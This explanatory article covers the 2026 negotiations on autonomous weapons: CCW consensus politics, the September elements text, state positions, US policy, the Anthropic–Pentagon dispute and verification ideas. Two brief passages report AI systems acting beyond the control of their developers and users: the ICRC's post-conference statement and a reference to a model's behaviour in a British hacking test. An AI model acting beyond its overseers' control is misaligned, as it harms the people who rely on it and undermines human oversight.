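By early December 2026, governments had agreed that the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. They had not agreed on any binding limit to the decisions left to such weapons. The anti-personnel mine was still the only autonomous weapon, in the Red Cross's broad sense of the term, that most states had banned. An AI system can also end up in charge without anyone having decided that it should be, if officials carry out its proposals with little thought.

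### Decisions that any state can block

The CCW is a framework to which states add separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon and binding only the states that join it. Many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons see the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent, because states adopted it before any army had used the lasers in war. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based largely on the official documents, 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined that protocol by May 2026.

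The parties decide by consensus, so any government can block a proposal. In 2023, for example, 14 states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, proposed a protocol that would have banned unpredictable autonomous weapons, but they could not get it adopted, as the Lieber Institute recounts in its article on China.

The same rule helps keep the largest military powers in the talks, since the other parties cannot outvote them. Japan argued in 2024 that rules will work only if the states with the most advanced technology help make them. A treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan's weapons but not those of these neighbours.

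### What the experts agreed in September 2026

A group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2017. In 2023 the parties asked it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands to the Conference on Disarmament, calls this a carefully crafted formula. The wording let governments discuss what rules might contain while they still disagreed about whether to have a treaty.

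The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings. Many states wanted it to follow a two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate all the others. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

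On 4 September the group adopted a text by consensus. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, but excludes cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack determine the specific target and the timing. According to the text, states should operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should suitably limit the types of target and the operation's duration, area and scale, and make it possible to deactivate the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

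A good deal was cut from the text during negotiations. In den Bosch explained one deletion in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Some delegations would not accept a paragraph that used "shall", because treaties use that word. Replacing it with "should" might have suggested that existing legal duties were optional, so he removed the paragraph. He also changed a passage on understanding how a weapon will behave, so that states would only have to ensure that the weapon could be understood, since understanding itself is difficult to ensure. A week later, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

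The agreed text specifies what states should limit but not how tightly. An officer who sends a munition after tanks for 20 minutes over 4 square kilometres clearly complies, but a government that sent one after people for ten hours over 400 square kilometres could also say that it had set a duration and an area and judged them suitable. Software that only proposes targets, such as Maven or Lavender, appears to fall outside the description because a person formally chooses what to attack. The warning about automation bias therefore does not cover the systems where that bias has probably mattered most.

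### Two more years of drafting

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference, with very different plans for what the experts should do next:

| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
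| Proposal in a conference paper | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted | A document whose legal force is undecided | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

The parties to the talks failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure. Reuters (2026), in *'Killer robots'*, reported that Russian objections to the rules forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and that negotiators argued for hours overnight about a few words. They finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November.

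The final document endorses the elements from September and gives the experts two years to turn them into an instrument, but it does not use the word "negotiate". The experts are to consider how existing law applies, which measures would help states follow it, and whether it needs further development. Their report must then recommend whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol. They will first meet on 1 March 2027 and have 20 days in all, compared with the 30 they needed to agree on the elements.

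Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The deal is a step forward because, for the first time, somebody has to write a complete text by a fixed date and address its legal force directly. But the experts also work by consensus, so any government that opposes a treaty can block the recommendation in 2028, as it could have in 2026.

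Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to negotiate outside the CCW. States did this with anti-personnel mines. After CCW talks in 1996 produced only restrictions, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they agreed on a ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared an attack by Russia, which was free to use mines. A treaty among willing states can therefore bind most of the world, but its members may leave if a hostile neighbour has not joined.

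### Where governments and the public stand

The UN General Assembly can act by majority. On 29 October its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, passed a draft resolution urging the CCW's parties to start negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. A related resolution had received 156 votes in 2025.

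Such resolutions are not binding, so states give up little by voting for them. Support was lower in Geneva, where the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that backed a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

Seven states led the group that wanted a protocol: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They argued that governments should resolve their remaining differences in negotiations instead of repeating the same discussions.

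The United States preferred a non-binding document because governments could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. In a 4 November paper, it added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians.

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but said each state should decide what form that control takes. A government could hardly break a commitment to human control if it also decided what the commitment meant.

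China has said since 2024 that it would support a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe", meaning once states agree on definitions and scope. The ban it proposed in a 2022 paper would apply only to weapons that met all five criteria, including indiscriminate effects and the lack of any way to terminate the weapon. China would allow any other autonomous weapon with "appropriate" human involvement.

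A treaty based on China's position would change almost nothing, although it sounds close to the seven states' position. Everything the treaty would ban is already illegal, because existing law forbids indiscriminate weapons.

European governments agree that people must keep control over lethal force but differ over how to ensure it. The Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026) explains that in September 2025 France, Germany and 37 other states said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. France would ban weapons that operate entirely outside human control and a chain of command, and permit "partially autonomous" ones. Britain did not join the statement. It asks for "context-appropriate" human involvement, which is close to the American standard. It also says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

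The European Union's defence fund pays only for projects that keep meaningful human control over lethal decisions, which gives the EU one practical way to influence how weapons are built. But European armed forces rely heavily on American software and cloud services, and may find it hard to enforce a stricter standard on systems they did not build.

The public is more sceptical of these weapons than the major military powers are. In an Ipsos poll published in 2021 for the campaign against killer robots, about three in five people across 28 countries opposed using them in war. Opinion may be less firm than that suggests, because voters, like generals, seem to be swayed by what rivals are developing. In experiments with Americans, published in 2016, Horowitz found that support rose considerably when people read that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons.

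### The Red Cross's two bans

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict or explain, and those that attack people directly. States could keep other autonomous weapons under human supervision and with limits on their use.

The ban on unpredictable weapons follows fairly directly from existing law, under which commanders are already expected to judge the likely harm to civilians. The ICRC said in a paper for the conference that the idea had wide support among the experts but was left out of their final text. One difficulty is deciding how predictable a weapon must be. Nobody can state the exact rule that any image-recognition program follows, so a strict reading would ban nearly all of them, while a loose one would accept a good average test score as sufficient.

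The ban on attacking people is more contentious. A munition that destroys a tank also kills its crew, so the ban would not stop software from determining who dies. It would also prevent a garrison from using an automatic gun against soldiers storming its walls, though the gun could still shoot down their rockets. The best argument for the ban is that sensors can recognise lawful targets far more easily among vehicles than among people. That argument would weaken if software could reliably judge people's conduct, but the ethical objection to a machine selecting people to kill would remain.

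After the conference, the ICRC repeated its call for a treaty and said that AI had shown it could act beyond the control of its developers and users.

### Is the existing law enough?

According to the Lieber Institute's article on American policy, the American delegation regularly makes three arguments against new law. The first is that the law of armed conflict already requires human judgment about distinction, proportionality and precaution. The second is that fixed standards of control would put armies that obey them at a disadvantage against enemies that don't. The third is that commanders, operators and the officials who approve weapons are already accountable for the results.

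The argument works well for weapons that are plainly unlawful. A munition that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is illegal to use among civilians, whether or not a treaty mentions software. The argument works less well for the question commanders face, which is how much uncertainty they may accept. The law sets no limit on how long a munition may search or how large an area it may cover, so lawyers in two countries could assess the same ten-hour mission in good faith and disagree. Such disagreements would lead to the "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that Austria warned of in September.

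The argument about handicaps is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the law already requires enough. If American commanders must exercise this judgment anyway, a treaty that spelled it out should restrict them little. A uniform threshold could still handicap them, because a rule strict enough for a munition over a town might make a gun that defends a ship ineffective. But the ICRC and the two-tier states don't propose one threshold for every weapon, so this is a reason to draft a treaty carefully rather than to have none.

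In their Lieber Institute article, Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani are fairly sympathetic to the flexibility of the American approach, but they think it could become "more formal than substantive" without minimum review procedures and stricter requirements for riskier functions. They cite reports of hurried approvals in Gaza.

### The American directive and its senior review

The main American check on autonomous weapons is a pair of reviews held long before any attack. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The Pentagon's policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the research chief for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They examine whether people could exercise appropriate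 judgment over the weapon, whether it would stay within the intended time and area, and whether its designers have made dangerous failures unlikely. By the second review, they also expect test results, training plans and a clear display for operators.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised guns that defend a base, ship or vehicle against objects such as missiles. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need, but not the separate legal review.

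Much therefore depends on whether the Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch the swarm has a specific target group, so it would count as semi-autonomous. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones search the area for individual tanks, software determines which ones belonged to the original formation, and senior officials may never have reviewed a weapon that does this. The directive doesn't specify whether the swarm may continue.

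The presidential memorandum of June 2026 required the Pentagon to update the directive and to review it every year. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum makes commanders at every level personally accountable for its rules on the use of AI. It is also meant to speed up the adoption of AI throughout national security. The update was due in September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

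### What the Senate committee would add

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to turn much of this policy into law. The directive has never defined "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the American mission to the UN said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate. The committee's draft spells out what a weapon must have, as the Arms Control Association reports:

- supervision by human operators, and enough data for them to monitor what it is doing;
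- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that returns the weapon to manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

The draft would also write the senior review into law and create a register of failures and near misses. The records would help investigators establish whether software or a person made a mistake, and the register would reveal a fault that looks like bad luck in any single unit. But the draft does not require a person to approve each strike, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. The committee gave the job of checking their reliability to the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

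Negotiators have not announced whether these clauses remain in the compromise defence bill. Until the bill becomes law, the Pentagon can change its policy without a vote in Congress.

The department is also building an organisation to field more such weapons. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September, would be the military's twelfth combatant command. A memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating, and 7 January for choosing its first commander. The new command needs legislation, but the memo says the defence secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act.

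The command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and to win "the cost exchange", meaning to destroy things that cost the enemy more than the drones cost the United States. The published wording contains nothing about human judgment. The directive will still apply to the command's weapons. However, the command's leaders will probably have to show how many drones they fielded, and nobody has yet said they must show how well people supervised those drones.

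### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic tried to set a limit on the Pentagon's use of its model Claude that American law does not set. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved. He said that using them this way would endanger civilians and American troops, and that the weapons would lack the judgment of trained soldiers. But he called partly autonomous weapons vital to defending democracies, said that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical too, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

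The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Elected leaders and Congress, unlike a company, answer to voters for such decisions. A commander also has to know that a system will work during an operation, when there is no time to ask a contractor whether a use breaks its terms.

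The Pentagon's point about authority is strong. If every supplier could add its own conditions, an army might have to follow a dozen codes of conduct, some of them foolish. But "lawful" is a weak limit, since no American law requires a person to approve each strike, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive most of its own policy. Anthropic's claim about reliability can be tested. Its own model's behaviour in the British hacking test that July supports the claim, at least for general models that plan and act over many steps, but does not show that narrow software for recognising tanks is unfit for use.

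When neither side gave way, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. OpenAI reached its own agreement, which included a clause referring to the Pentagon's existing requirements for human control. Such a clause avoids the dispute over authority, but depending on its exact terms, it could become weaker if the Pentagon weakens those requirements.

The June memorandum adopted the Pentagon's position on suppliers. It requires contracts to bar suppliers from disabling or degrading important systems without federal approval. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, it also directs officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies.

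In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the supply-chain label was unlawful and that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with the company, which made no sense if officials feared sabotage. The ruling concerns how the government may punish a supplier and does not require the Pentagon to accept anyone's conditions or to buy Claude. Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was also contesting a separate designation under another statute before a federal appeals court in Washington.

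### How could anyone check?

If governments agreed in 2028 that a person must approve every strike on people, each would want to know whether its rivals obeyed. Just Security describes the Altius, an American drone that can find and track targets by itself. The manufacturer says an operator still decides whether it attacks, but an army could change that overnight with a software update.

States now mostly check themselves by reviewing their new weapons, as a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires, but they publish few of these reviews. As the Lieber Institute notes in its article on China, outside scrutiny comes mainly from the Red Cross, UN fact-finding missions and the International Criminal Court, which usually get involved only after people have died.

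Rules on endurance, range and radio links are easier to verify than a rule requiring human approval, because an inspector could check the hardware. A munition whose battery lasts 20 minutes cannot search for ten hours, and a drone with no antenna, like the Molniya that fell in Zaporizhzhia, could not have received anyone's approval after launch. These checks are imperfect, since an army can fit a bigger battery, and an antenna doesn't prove that there was a person at the other end.

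In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way to check that a person had approved an attack. The control station would record each attack, including what the operator saw and when she gave the order. A computer would reduce the record to a short code, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the record. The state would keep the record secret but send the code to an international body at once. If somebody later questioned an attack, the state would have to produce a record that matched the code.

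To see how such checks might work, suppose that an army makes 10,000 strikes, 50 of them without approval, and inspectors can request any records. Checking 100 records at random would give them about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one unapproved strike, and checking 600 would raise that to about 95 per cent. The times in the records would also show whether an operator had spent ten minutes or 20 seconds on a target, which no other method of verification would reveal.

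The scheme has serious weaknesses. It cannot stop a state from leaving strikes out of the record, and a program could enter a false approval as the attack happens, so that the record matches. Inspectors could look for signs of this, such as one operator approving attacks in two places at once, but a careful cheat would avoid leaving such signs. Few armies would show a rival what their operators see, even months later.

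States sometimes obey rules that nobody verifies. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and armies have largely kept to it, partly because they gain little from blinding soldiers. An army that keeps losing its radio links to jamming would gain much more by dropping human approval. Its rivals would have good reason to suspect it had done so, but few ways to find out.
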